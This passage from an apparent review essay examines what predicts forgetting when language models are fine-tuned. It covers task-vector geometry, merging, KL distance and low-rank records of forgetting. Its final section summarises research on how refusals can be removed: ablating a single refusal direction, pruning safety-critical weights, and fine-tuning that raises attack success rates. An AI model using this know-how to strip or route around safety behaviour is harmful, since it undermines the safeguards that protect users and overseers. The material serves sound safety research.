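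*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compares the cosine between task vectors with two reference values. McClendon used reinforcement learning to train one Qwen3-8B model on the easiest tasks in a benchmark for digital assistants and another on harder ones. The cosine between their task vectors was 0.06 to 0.10, well above the value for random LoRA updates and well below that for two checkpoints of the same run. The merged model did as well as one trained on both sets of tasks. However, all the trained models solved only 12% to 16% of the 168 test tasks, so the experiment could have missed a moderate amount of interference.

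Experiments that deliberately change the angle show that orthogonality isn't sufficient, though it may well help. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merged LoRA models lost significant accuracy when their updates were less orthogonal. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that forcing strict orthogonality between the outputs of merged LoRA modules did not keep the concepts the modules represented separate.

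### Predicting whether two models will merge

Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, tested cosine as a predictor on the same eight image tasks. They measured how much of each task's gain from fine-tuning survived in a merged model, and found no clear relation to the cosine between that task's vector and the merged one. A comparison of subspaces did much better:

$$\mathrm{SAR}=\frac{\lVert \Pi\,\Delta_{\text{task}}\rVert_F}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{task}}\rVert_F}$$

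Here $\Pi$ projects onto the leading output directions (left singular vectors) of the merged weight change. This subspace alignment ratio (SAR) is near 1 if the merged change is strong in the directions that the task needs. Across eight tasks, its correlation with the surviving gain was 0.88. The digit and traffic-sign tasks, which resemble each other, had high ratios and did well, while more isolated tasks, such as recognising textures and car models, did badly. Eight tasks is a small sample, but an intervention also supports the link, since giving every direction in the merged change equal strength improved both alignment and accuracy.

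Greater overlap went with better merging here, but other researchers treat overlap as the problem. *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging* (2025) selects models whose update subspaces overlap as little as possible. Task-singular-vector merging, described in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), takes the main directions of each task's update and makes them perpendicular to those of the other tasks before recombining them. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that this reduced a measure of overlap and raised accuracy for sets of 8, 14 and 20 image tasks.

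Both findings can be true. Similar tasks tend to change the weights along the same directions in compatible ways, so pairs with more overlap merge well. For a fixed set of tasks, removing the overlap can still help, because it stops one task's update from distorting or exaggerating another's along a shared direction. As with representations, the effect of overlap depends on whether the tasks require compatible changes along the shared directions.

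In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 28 possible predictors of a merged model's accuracy. They fine-tuned two versions of CLIP on 20 image tasks, merged all 190 pairs with five methods, and fitted a weighted sum of the predictors to the merged accuracy. To test the fit, they held out every pair that involved a given task. The average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.54 for one version and 0.65 for the other.

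Removing cosine, distance and the other direct comparisons of task vectors lowered the correlation by only about 0.01, compared with 0.15 and 0.13 for the gradient measures. The most useful gradient measure was the distance between the two models' gradients, which depends on their size as well as the angle between them. Gradient cosines got much smaller weights. Overlap between the leading input directions of the two updates predicted better merging with all five methods.

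Some updates may also merge badly with any other update. *Will it Merge?* (2026) scores each update by merging it repeatedly with random sets of others, and finds that the scores vary more than they would by chance. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a score averages over important differences, because success in their experiments depended on the partner and on the merging method. Forgetting raises a similar question about whether a dataset damages everything or only certain abilities.

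### From merging to sequential training

Results from merging apply only partly to forgetting. In merging, both updates start from the same weights, whereas in sequential training the second update starts where the first ended, so the first affects the second's direction. *MeMo* (2026) argues that merging therefore can't produce the kind of interference that drives forgetting in sequential fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues found that new updates in their networks concentrated on the steep directions left by training on the old task, which suggests why this difference could matter. An update computed from the original weights isn't affected by the structure that the other fine-tuning created, so merging experiments may underestimate interference in sequential training.

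Merging and forgetting are also measured differently. A merged model is usually scored on all its tasks, after researchers tune the scale of the task vectors on validation data. Forgetting is measured only on the old task, and ordinary training includes no such adjustment afterwards.

Merging can still cause a lot of interference in language models. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added the task vectors of models fine-tuned separately on science, medicine and finance. The vectors interfered strongly, and the interference increased with the number of models. Merging also did not reduce forgetting in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, which suggests that its models had moved further apart than those in most merging research.

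One test with sequential LoRA training contradicts the idea that orthogonal skills interfere less. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) used synthetic tasks with chosen angles between their gradient subspaces. Forgetting correlated at 0.994 with $1-\cos^2\theta_{\min}$, where $\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest principal angle. This quantity is largest when the subspaces are perpendicular, so the most orthogonal tasks caused the most forgetting. Doan and colleagues' bound instead contains $\cos^2\theta_{\min}$, which is smallest when the subspaces are perpendicular. Tasks built around a single angle are bound to give a tidier result than real datasets, but the disagreement shows that the angle's effect on forgetting depends heavily on what else varies with it.

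### Comparing the shape of two updates

*Geometry Conflict* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of weight-change geometry in language models trained on tasks in sequence. The paper summarises each layer's update $\Delta$ by the matrix $\Delta^\top\Delta$. For an input direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top\Delta^\top\Delta\,v=\lVert\Delta v\rVert^2$, so the matrix records how strongly the update changes the layer's response to inputs in each direction.

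To compare two updates, Wang and colleagues project both matrices onto a shared set of directions. Call the results $A$ and $B$. The geometry conflict between them is

$$\gamma=\frac{\operatorname{tr}A+\operatorname{tr}B-2\operatorname{tr}\big((A^{1/2}BA^{1/2})^{1/2}\big)}{\operatorname{tr}A+\operatorname{tr}B}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator is the squared Bures–Wasserstein distance, a standard way to compare covariance matrices (tables that describe how a cloud of points spreads in each direction). When both matrices are diagonal, with entries $a_i$ and $b_i$, the formula becomes

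$$\gamma=\frac{\sum_i(\sqrt{a_i}-\sqrt{b_i})^2}{\sum_i(a_i+b_i)}$$

A layer with two inputs is enough to show how the score behaves.

| Second update, compared with the first | $A$ | $B$ | $\gamma$ | Cosine between the updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | diag(4, 0) | diag(4, 0) | 0/8 = 0 | 1 |
| Same direction, half the length | diag(4, 0) | diag(1, 0) | (2 − 1)²/5 = 0.2 | 1 |
| Same length, responds to the other input | diag(4, 0) | diag(0, 4) | (4 + 4)/8 = 1 | 0 |
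| Exact reverse | diag(4, 0) | diag(4, 0) | 0/8 = 0 | −1 |

Updates that respond to entirely separate inputs get the highest possible conflict score, even though they are the ideal case in task arithmetic. The score measures mismatch between two tasks, which does not necessarily mean that they interfere.

An update and its exact reverse get a score of 0, because $(-\Delta)^\top(-\Delta)=\Delta^\top\Delta$. The reverse update would erase everything learned from the first, yet a score of 0 indicates perfect compatibility. This problem can arise in practice. Adding the toxicity vector to GPT-2 made most of its output toxic and subtracting it left almost none toxic, but the two changes have the same $\Delta^\top\Delta$ apart from scale. By contrast, *TIES-Merging* (2023) separates each weight change into a sign and a magnitude to resolve opposing signs before merging.

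More generally, any rotation of the layer's outputs leaves $\Delta^\top\Delta$ unchanged. The score therefore depends on which inputs an update responds to and how strongly, but not on the direction in which it changes the outputs. In terms of the overlap view, it measures whether two tasks use the same features, but not whether they require compatible outputs.

### Forgetting in five sizes of Qwen3

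Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 14 subjects in turn. Each subject had 1,000 examples from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used four training strategies: plain sequential fine-tuning, EWC, a method that replays old data (FOREVER) and one that merges models during training (AIMMerging). After each new subject, they measured how far the scores on earlier subjects had fallen from their peak.

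They then compared forgetting with several quantities, using Spearman correlations, which depend only on how well two rankings agree. The table gives the absolute values of these correlations. "Pairwise conflict" is the average $\gamma$ between the updates for different subjects. "Mismatch with the current model" compares those updates with the change the model has accumulated.

| Model | Update norm | Pairwise conflict | Mismatch with the current model |
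|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 1.7B | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 4B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 14B | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| All | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that forgetting happens when a new update doesn't fit the current state of the model, and that neither the size of the update nor a comparison of isolated tasks can capture this. The trend with model size is encouraging for work on large models, but it rests on few runs. The 250 measurements come from 20 training sequences, four for each model size, and the 95% confidence interval for the 14B figure runs from 0.32 to 0.87. A second version of the mismatch measure reached only 0.45 overall, slightly below the update norm.

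The appendix records forgetting as a negative number, so the correlation of −0.59 for mismatch with the current model means that greater mismatch went with more forgetting. The correlation for pairwise conflict is +0.30, which means that higher pairwise conflict scores went with less forgetting. That is odd for a measure of conflict, but it makes sense if updates that respond to separate inputs get high scores and interfere little with each other.

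In the appendix, a simpler measure, the norm of the merged update, correlates slightly more strongly with forgetting (0.64) than mismatch does (0.59). The two may partly measure the same thing, because $\gamma$ also depends on size. If the model's accumulated change had exactly the same shape as one task's update but were four times as long, the score would be $(4-1)^2/(4^2+1)\approx0.53$. The accumulated change and forgetting also both tend to grow during training, which could produce a correlation by itself. A fair test would compare steps at which the accumulated change is equally large.

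The correlation with mismatch also depends on the training strategy. It was 0.70 for plain sequential fine-tuning, 0.42 for EWC, 0.10 for replay and 0.01 for merging. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting varying less under replay and merging.

### Which old task suffers

Ranking individual abilities by how much they will decline is harder. Wang and colleagues examined 1,820 pairs of an earlier subject and a newly learned one. No pairwise measure they tried, including geometry conflict, subspace alignment and gradient cosine, correlated above 0.04 with the immediate change in the earlier subject's score. In the smaller models, geometry conflict correlated weakly, at about 0.3, with the earlier subject's total fall from its best score, but this correlation shrank to 0.12 at 8B and 0.02 at 14B.

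The worst losses came when the 4B model learned mathematics under EWC. Its score fell by 12.9 points in history, 9.7 in law and 9.1 in biology, though the geometry conflict between mathematics and these subjects was 0.12, 0.05 and 0.82 respectively. Learning mathematics lowered scores in almost every subject, so no comparison between pairs of subjects could have explained much of the loss.

### Comparison with gradient conflict

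Wang and colleagues also measured the cosines between the tasks' gradients. The best gradient measure had a correlation of 0.32 with forgetting, compared with 0.59 for mismatch with the current model. But gradients correlated more strongly with the average score on old subjects, at 0.46 compared with 0.28 for mismatch.

The two measures also peak in different parts of the network. About 90% of the layers with the highest geometry conflict were in the MLP or in the value projections, which determine what information attention passes on. About 85% of the layers with the most opposed gradients were query and key projections, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others. For this reason, Wang and colleagues see the measures as complementary.

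It was a poor test of gradient conflict, though. All 14 subjects consist of exam questions with worked answers, and their gradients mostly pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of around 0.6 in every part of the network and only 1% to 3% of cosines negative. Fine-tuning data that taught a model to answer harmful requests would probably oppose the gradient of its refusals far more often.

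Wang and colleagues also used geometry conflict to control merging. Their method applies a stronger correction in layers where the updates conflict more. On the 8B model it scored 63.7% across the 14 subjects, compared with 62.9% for the best competing method that uses no old data and 65.3% for training on all subjects together. When they removed the conflict-based control from the 0.6B model, accuracy fell only from 27.1% to about 26.7%. These results modestly support using geometry conflict to guide merging, but Wang and colleagues do not present them as proof that mismatch causes forgetting.

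### When the measurement becomes available

Wang and colleagues computed their scores from finished updates, so their figures are after-the-fact correlations. The developer with the medical notes could compute $\gamma$ only after fine-tuning the model, and could then test its refusals directly.

Interference might be detectable early in training. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors quickly turn towards their final direction, and that merging two image tasks worked about as well with vectors taken after a few hundred steps as with vectors from the end of training. A developer could train briefly on each candidate dataset and compare the partial updates, but neither group tested whether this comparison predicts forgetting.

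The developer would also need a task vector for refusals, which they could get by subtracting the weights before safety training from the weights after it. Some researchers search such differences for a subspace responsible for safety. Geometry conflict would be a risky way to compare this task vector with the update from the medical notes, because an update that exactly reversed the safety training would score 0.

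## The view that similarity measures add little

Overlap between representations, angles between gradients, curvature along an update and comparisons of task vectors all measure how one particular task affects another. Sceptics argue that most forgetting doesn't depend on which tasks are paired. Some abilities are fragile whatever the model learns next, and some training runs damage almost everything. On this view, a developer who knows how fragile each ability is and how far the training moves the model can already predict most forgetting without measuring similarity.

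### The record of past forgetting

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned separate copies of OLMo, a language model with public pretraining data, on 85 tasks such as translation and question answering. After each run, they recorded how much the loss had risen on each of about 140,000 passages from the pretraining data. The results form a table $Z$ with one row per task and one column per passage. They then approximated the table by a sum of $r$ simple products:

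$$Z_{ij}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{r}\alpha_i^{(k)}\beta_j^{(k)}$$

With $r=1$, each entry is the product of one number for the task, $\alpha_i$, and one number for the passage, $\beta_j$. If these numbers are all positive, $\alpha_i$ is how damaging the task is in general and $\beta_j$ is how fragile the passage is in general. Here is a made-up example of such a table.

| | Passage 1 (β = 0.1) | Passage 2 (β = 0.2) | Passage 3 (β = 0.4) |
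|---|---|---|---|
| Task A (α = 1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Task B (α = 3) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Task B damages every passage three times as much as task A does, and passage 3 is always damaged most. The damage does not depend on how similar a task and a passage are, so measuring their similarity does not help explain it.

For the OLMo models, the rank-1 approximation explained more than half of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 > 0.5$), and the rank-3 approximation explained about 69%. Interference could account for some of the remaining variation.

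Jin and Ren also tested whether similarity between a task and a passage predicted forgetting in OLMo-1B. All four of their similarity measures had correlations with forgetting between -0.1 and 0.1.

| Measure | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | −0.049 | −0.035 |
| Similarity of final-layer representations | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Dot product of the passage's gradient and the actual weight change | −0.003 | −0.009 |
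| Negative dot product of the two gradients | 0.061 | 0.052 |

The gradient results are the most damaging for geometry, because dot products could have picked up general fragility too.

### How much the low correlations prove

General fragility can't fully explain the low correlations. A measure that perfectly captured the half of the variation that the rank-1 table misses would still correlate with forgetting at about $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.7$. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain them either. When Jin and Ren retrained OLMo-7B on eight tasks with a different random seed, the two runs' patterns of forgetting correlated at 0.94.

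A better defence is that the gradient measures are noisy, because each gradient and weight change was compressed with a random projection to save storage. Projecting to 10,000 dimensions, for example, adds an error of about 0.01 to each cosine. That error would hide a cosine of 0.001, which in a model with a billion weights is about 30 times the spread expected by chance.

The low correlation for final-layer representations is less surprising, because their similarity doesn't reflect how much the model still has to learn.

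Yang and colleagues found a much stronger link between gradients and forgetting, but they measured it across exam questions within a single training run. The two results are compatible if gradients help identify easily forgotten answers within a run but are little help in predicting which of 85 tasks will damage a given passage.

Similarity might also predict the loss of a whole ability better than the loss of a single passage. If a measure correlates at 0.06 with forgetting on single passages, and everything else affecting each passage is independent noise, averaging over 1,000 passages with the same similarity to the new task would raise the correlation to almost 0.9. However, the low-rank pattern shows that much of the remaining variation is shared between passages. A generally damaging task raises the loss on most passages at once, and averaging doesn't remove that shared effect. A fair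 test of similarity would therefore have to average over passages and account for how damaging each task is.

The rank-1 pattern also differs between models. On a common set of 19 tasks, the rank-3 approximation had an $R^2$ above 0.88 for the older Pythia and MPT models, about 0.75 for OLMo-7B and about 0.65 for OLMo2. In an experiment with rotated digits, Jin and Ren found simpler patterns when the new rotations lay outside the range the network had already learned. They suggest that models with broader knowledge forget in more complicated ways. If so, the pairing of tasks may matter more in newer models than these results imply.

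### Predicting forgetting from 30 examples

Jin and Ren used the table to predict the forgetting that new tasks would cause, the way a film service predicts a viewer's ratings from other viewers' ratings. After training on a new task, they measured forgetting on 30 random examples, then filled in the rest of that task's row from the patterns in earlier rows.

For the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B, they predicted which previously correct answers would become wrong. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted new errors that occurred with the share of actual new errors that they predicted. Random guessing scores 6.4 out of 100.

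| Method | Tasks like the earlier ones | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One number for the task plus one for the example | 55.81 | 43.57 |
| Average of the most similar rows | 56.87 | 44.11 |
| Low-rank completion of the table | 58.16 | 42.91 |
| Trained text similarity | 55.46 | 42.95 |
| Text similarity and table combined | 59.36 | 42.98 |

The first method's results strongly support the sceptics. The method includes no interaction between tasks and examples, yet it came within 2.4 points of low-rank completion on familiar kinds of task and slightly outperformed it on the others.

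The comparison is less one-sided if we consider when each method can make a prediction. The methods that use only the table need test results from the new run, so they give early readings rather than forecasts. Trained text similarity did almost as well without those results, so it can make forecasts once it has been trained on earlier runs. However, it compares texts with a separate embedding model, so its success is not evidence that the geometry inside OLMo predicts interference.

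The predictions had some practical value. When Jin and Ren mixed old examples into the new training, choosing those with the highest predicted forgetting reduced forgetting of other pretraining text more than choosing at random. Choosing them by gradient dot products did no better than chance. But limiting the rise in loss on old text did not preserve every ability. On a test of instruction following, OLMo-7B's score fell from 39.9 to 21.0 without old examples and to 21.1 with those chosen by predicted forgetting.

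### What similarity adds to the record

Similarity predicted forgetting better in an earlier paper. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected a language model's errors one at a time and recorded which of its previously correct answers became wrong.

One case shows why ordinary text similarity can fail to predict interference. Correcting FLAN-T5's answer to a question about evaluation research made it misjudge whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates. The correction lowered the scores of the words "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78, although neither word was a plausible answer to the research question. A small part of this change carried over to the weight-loss question, where the two words' scores had been only 0.07 apart, and reversed their order. The error came from a shared internal change and a narrow margin, neither of which is visible in the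 text.

They compared three predictors. The first predicts that the model will again lose answers it has often lost before. The second combines the overlap between the starting model's final-layer representations with the observed change in scores on the corrected example. The third combines a similarity measure trained on past cases with how often the model has lost each answer.

| Model and trained weights | Past frequency | Untrained overlap | Trained similarity |
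|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, output layer | 62.96 | 69.57 | 79.32 |
| BART0, all weights | 55.75 | 43.26 | 67.19 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, output layer | 59.95 | 68.37 | 67.81 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | 48.43 | 12.74 | 51.51 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 41.42 | 17.50 | 42.99 |

When only the output layer changed, the features stayed fixed, as the simplest version of the overlap view assumes. Untrained overlap then predicted forgetting better than past frequency did in both models shown. When all the weights changed, it predicted forgetting much worse than past frequency did. The overlap view therefore works well under the conditions its mathematics assumes, but most fine-tuning doesn't meet them.

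Trained similarity beat the past frequency of forgetting in every row, though by less than two points in the largest model. When the new tasks were unlike those used for training, similarity was a poor replacement for past frequency but improved the score when added to it. In that test on BART0, past frequency scored 46.24, similarity alone 34.85 and the two together 50.12.

### How far the model moves

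The second sceptical argument is that the distance a model moves matters more than the direction. *RL's Razor* measures this distance by the change in the model's answers. For a prompt $x$ from the new task, with $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\Vert\,\pi)=\sum_y\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

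It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the fine-tuned model stops giving answers that the starting model often gave.

Two models can learn a task equally well and still differ greatly in KL divergence. Suppose a network has to name any even digit when it sees an image of a 4. At first it gives probability 0.5 to "4", 0.3 to "8" and 0.2 to "9".

| Model | "4" | "8" | "9" | Correct | KL from the start |
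|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 80% | 0 |
| Keeps its preferences among even digits | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.43 |
| Switches to "8" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% | 2.20 |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy given answers, which can force a switch like the one in the last row. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers among those the model already produces, so it tends to preserve the model's preferences.

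*RL's Razor* tested the idea on a network trained on both this digit task and clothing recognition. Further training on digits alone made the network forget the clothing task, and a curve based only on the KL divergence on digits fitted the forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Reinforcement learning and supervised training with two different sets of labels all fell on the same curve. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, science or tool use, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.71. The size of the weight change, the sparsity of the update and the rank of the gradients did not consistently track forgetting.

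Harsher training could produce such correlations by itself, so an intervention gives better evidence. For the digit task, the researchers calculated the perfectly accurate set of labels with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

The result is attractive to developers because it needs no data from old tasks, but it does need the fine-tuned model, so it gives an early reading at best. The starting model's loss on the training answers might give a rough forecast, since the model usually has to change more to produce answers to which it assigned low probability. In the overlap formula, this loss corresponds to how much the model still has to learn.

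Distance in KL is also not entirely separate from geometry. For a small weight change $\Delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\Vert\,\pi)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F_{\text{new}}\,\Delta$$

where $F_{\text{new}}$ is the starting model's Fisher matrix on the new task's prompts. The curvature view predicts forgetting by a similar expression that uses the Hessian of the old task. The two will rank updates similarly if the same directions are steep for both tasks, as Peng and colleagues' explanation of adversarial alignment would suggest. KL divergence therefore depends on direction as well as size, which may be why it did better than the plain size of the weight change.

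### Reinforcement learning, LoRA and learning rate

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training for similar gains on the new task. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured how far scores fell on the other tasks and on competition mathematics and two safety datasets. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* reports the same difference for a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text.

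Neither paper found that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model was the main reason for the advantage. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty made little difference in most of their tests. They attribute the advantage to on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates itself as it trains.

They illustrate the mechanism with a model whose answers follow bell curves. If the model has only one peak, moving it towards the new task pulls it away from the old one, and reinforcement learning forgets slightly more than supervised training. If the model has separate peaks for old and new behaviour, reinforcement learning can move the new peak and leave the old one largely intact, while supervised training makes the same gain on the new task but loses 0.12 of the overlap with the old peak. The model with separate peaks is probably closer to a language model, which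 already has many kinds of behaviour.

Supervised training on correct answers generated by the starting model caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training data can therefore start close to the model's own behaviour and still move the model away from that behaviour. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially.

The learning rate also had a large effect. With supervised training, a rate of 0.0001 gave high scores on the new task but often caused severe forgetting. At 0.00001, the models forgot less but did not reach the same new-task performance, even with more training. In Jin and Ren's experiments on OLMo-7B, raising the rate from 0.000002 to 0.000005 increased forgetting on all examples. It also raised the $R^2$ of the rank-3 approximation from 0.75 to 0.96, so the pattern of forgetting was simpler at the higher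 rate.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) show in *Simple Recipe Works* that reinforcement learning is not always enough to prevent forgetting. They trained a model that controls a simulated robot on a series of tasks, and then removed one part of their method at a time. They measured forgetting as the average fall in success rate on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

| Training method | Forgetting | Final average success |
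|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained model, reinforcement learning and LoRA | 0.3 | 81.2% |
| Supervised training in place of reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 29.9% |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 40.9 | 7.3% |
| Small pretrained model with 12 million parameters | 11.4 | 13.1% |

Low rank alone does not explain LoRA's benefit. With the maximum rank raised to 512, LoRA's average update had an effective rank of 303, close to the 325 of full fine-tuning, but forgetting was only 0.6 points. The full fine-tuning update was about ten times larger, measured by the sum of its singular values, which supports the argument from distance. It was also spread much less evenly across layers, so size may not be the only cause. Full fine-tuning left the robot far below its starting success rate of about 57%, so these results compare LoRA with a run that had largely failed.

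The same study contains some evidence that geometry matters. Hu and colleagues measured the curvature of the pretraining tasks along the new task's gradient, scaled by the largest curvature of any weight. It was 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one, in line with the difference in forgetting. But the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for any single explanation.

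### Whole-model geometry

Another group of measurements describes the shape of a single model's weights or representations. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues tested whether such measurements predict performance. They pretrained 108 language models with 4 to 75 million parameters, varying the amount of data, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. They then fine-tuned the models on code or on web pages about mathematics and measured the loss on their pretraining data.

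The main measurement was the effective rank (the number of directions in use) of the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final activations into scores for each word. Other measurements covered how closely the matrix's vectors point in the same direction, how evenly they spread, and similar properties of the final-layer activations.

No geometric measurement raised $R^2$ by more than 0.012 in predicting the loss on old data once a baseline included model size, training computation and the amount of data. Without that baseline, the effective rank of the activations had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with this loss after training on code and 0.88 after training on mathematics. But model size could explain such correlations, because larger models have lower losses and different geometry.

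With training settings held constant, even the direction of the remaining relationship depended on the training data. Greater cosine similarity among final-layer activations was associated with a higher loss after training on code (0.27) and a lower loss after training on mathematics (−0.27). Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that these measurements mainly reflect how developers trained a model.

This is a useful warning about raw correlations, but it doesn't test interference. Effective rank has the same value whether the next dataset contains medical notes or computer code, so it can't predict which will do more harm. The regressions also predicted the final loss on old data rather than the rise in loss, and final loss depends heavily on how good the model was to begin with. Measures that compare two tasks could fail the same kind of test, but measurements of one model can't show that they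 would.

### Forgetting in released models

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* compares almost 30 pairs of models before and after further training, most of them already released by their developers. It counts individual questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly afterwards, because gains on other questions can offset these losses in an average score. It also subtracts the losses expected from guessing. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, about 2% of all questions are lucky guesses that later fail.

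Most forgetting was low to moderate (moderate means 10% to 20% of questions). Losses were largest for questions about culture and general knowledge after instruction tuning and after most reasoning training that started from a base model. Losses affected the same subjects in several model families, which fits the sceptics' claim that some knowledge is generally fragile. Reasoning training on small datasets caused little forgetting, as expected if the argument from distance is right.

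The results for large datasets are harder to reconcile with either sceptical argument. Some models trained on a broad mixture of reasoning problems forgot little, while models trained narrowly on code forgot a lot. In the paper, no single factor, including data size, model size and starting model, explained the differences. Some of the apparent loss came from the form of the answers, such as replies written inside Python code.

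In these comparisons, supervised and reinforcement learning produced similar patterns of forgetting, unlike in *RL's Razor* and the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Released models also differ in data, length of training and many other choices, so the comparisons don't overturn those controlled results. But they suggest that the choice of algorithm alone is a poor guide to how much a released model has forgotten.

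### Which ability suffers

The two sceptical arguments combine into one prediction. The distance a model moves estimates how damaging the training is, and the record of past forgetting estimates how fragile each ability is. Multiplying the two estimates gives the rank-1 table. A geometric measure is useful only if it improves on that product.

Distance alone can't predict whether a run will harm arithmetic more than refusals, and averaging over abilities hides that difference. Chen and colleagues included safety tests among the old tasks, but their main measure of forgetting is the average drop across all of them. On Qwen3, update size also tracked overall forgetting better than pairwise geometry conflict did, but it didn't indicate which abilities would decline.

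This limitation matters less for the developer with the medical notes, who wants to compare how several datasets affect one ability, refusal. The fragility of refusals is the same in every comparison, so the rank-1 prediction ranks the datasets only by how damaging they are in general. The developer could train briefly on each one, measure the KL divergence on its own prompts and choose the dataset with the lowest divergence.

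That ranking would fail if a dataset changed the model only slightly overall but strongly affected refusals. Suppose one dataset gives a KL divergence of 0.1 and another 0.3, but each unit of divergence from the first does five times as much harm to refusals. The first would then do about 1.7 times as much damage, although it ranks as safer by distance. To detect this in advance, the developer would need to know which parts of the network the refusals depend on and whether the new training changes them.

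## Whether safety behaviour has its own place in the network

The distance a model moves can't reveal whether a dataset that changes the model only slightly will still weaken its refusals. For that, the developer with the medical notes needs to know which parts of the network produce them. If refusals have their own set of directions, the developer could measure how much of a weight change $\Delta$ falls within that set:

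$$\text{safety share}=\frac{\lVert P\Delta\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2}$$

where $P$ projects onto the safety directions. A high share would be a warning. But if refusals use the same directions as everything else, useful training could score as high as harmful training, and the score would show only that the model is learning something.

Some defences already assume that safety behaviour has a separate set of directions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SafeLoRA, which derives a safety subspace from the weight difference between the aligned and unaligned versions of a model. If a LoRA update differs too much from its projection onto that subspace, SafeLoRA replaces it with the projection. AsFT similarly constrains the gradient at every training step.

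### A refusal direction and a small set of weights

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence for a separate place. It compared average activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and found one direction in each model that tracked refusals. This is now usually called the refusal direction. Changing the activations along this direction was enough to change whether the model refused.

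The side effects were small. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by at most 1.5 points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, so the direction probably affects some answers besides refusals. Arditi and colleagues also say it is unclear what the direction represents, and that it could be "harm" or "danger".

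Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights specific to safety in two Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight for its importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary instructions. After excluding the weights that also mattered to ordinary instructions, they were left with about 3% of the weights that mattered a lot to refusals. The weights that scored highest for refusals before this exclusion also supported general ability. Removing them lowered average accuracy on six ordinary tasks from 58% to about 35%.

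If refusals depend on 3% of the weights, freezing those weights should preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions while freezing the weights most important to safety. After 100 examples, the ASR was 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with about two thirds of the weights frozen. Freezing helped more after ten examples, when the ASR was 53% without it and 23% with it. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

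This is a serious problem for prediction, because training on the medical notes could weaken the refusals without changing any safety-critical weight. A low safety share therefore wouldn't be reassuring. But the evidence is mixed. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that two other groups preserved refusals by freezing the neurons or layers they had identified.

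*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) offers more recent support for the idea that safety behaviour has a separate place in the network. The gradient of safety examples lies mostly in a few directions, the strongest of which are nearly opposite to the gradients of harmful examples. In one test, training Llama 3.1 8B to summarise conversations raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 30.9%. Further training on a single refusal lowered the ASR to zero and left the summarisation score unchanged at 71.3.

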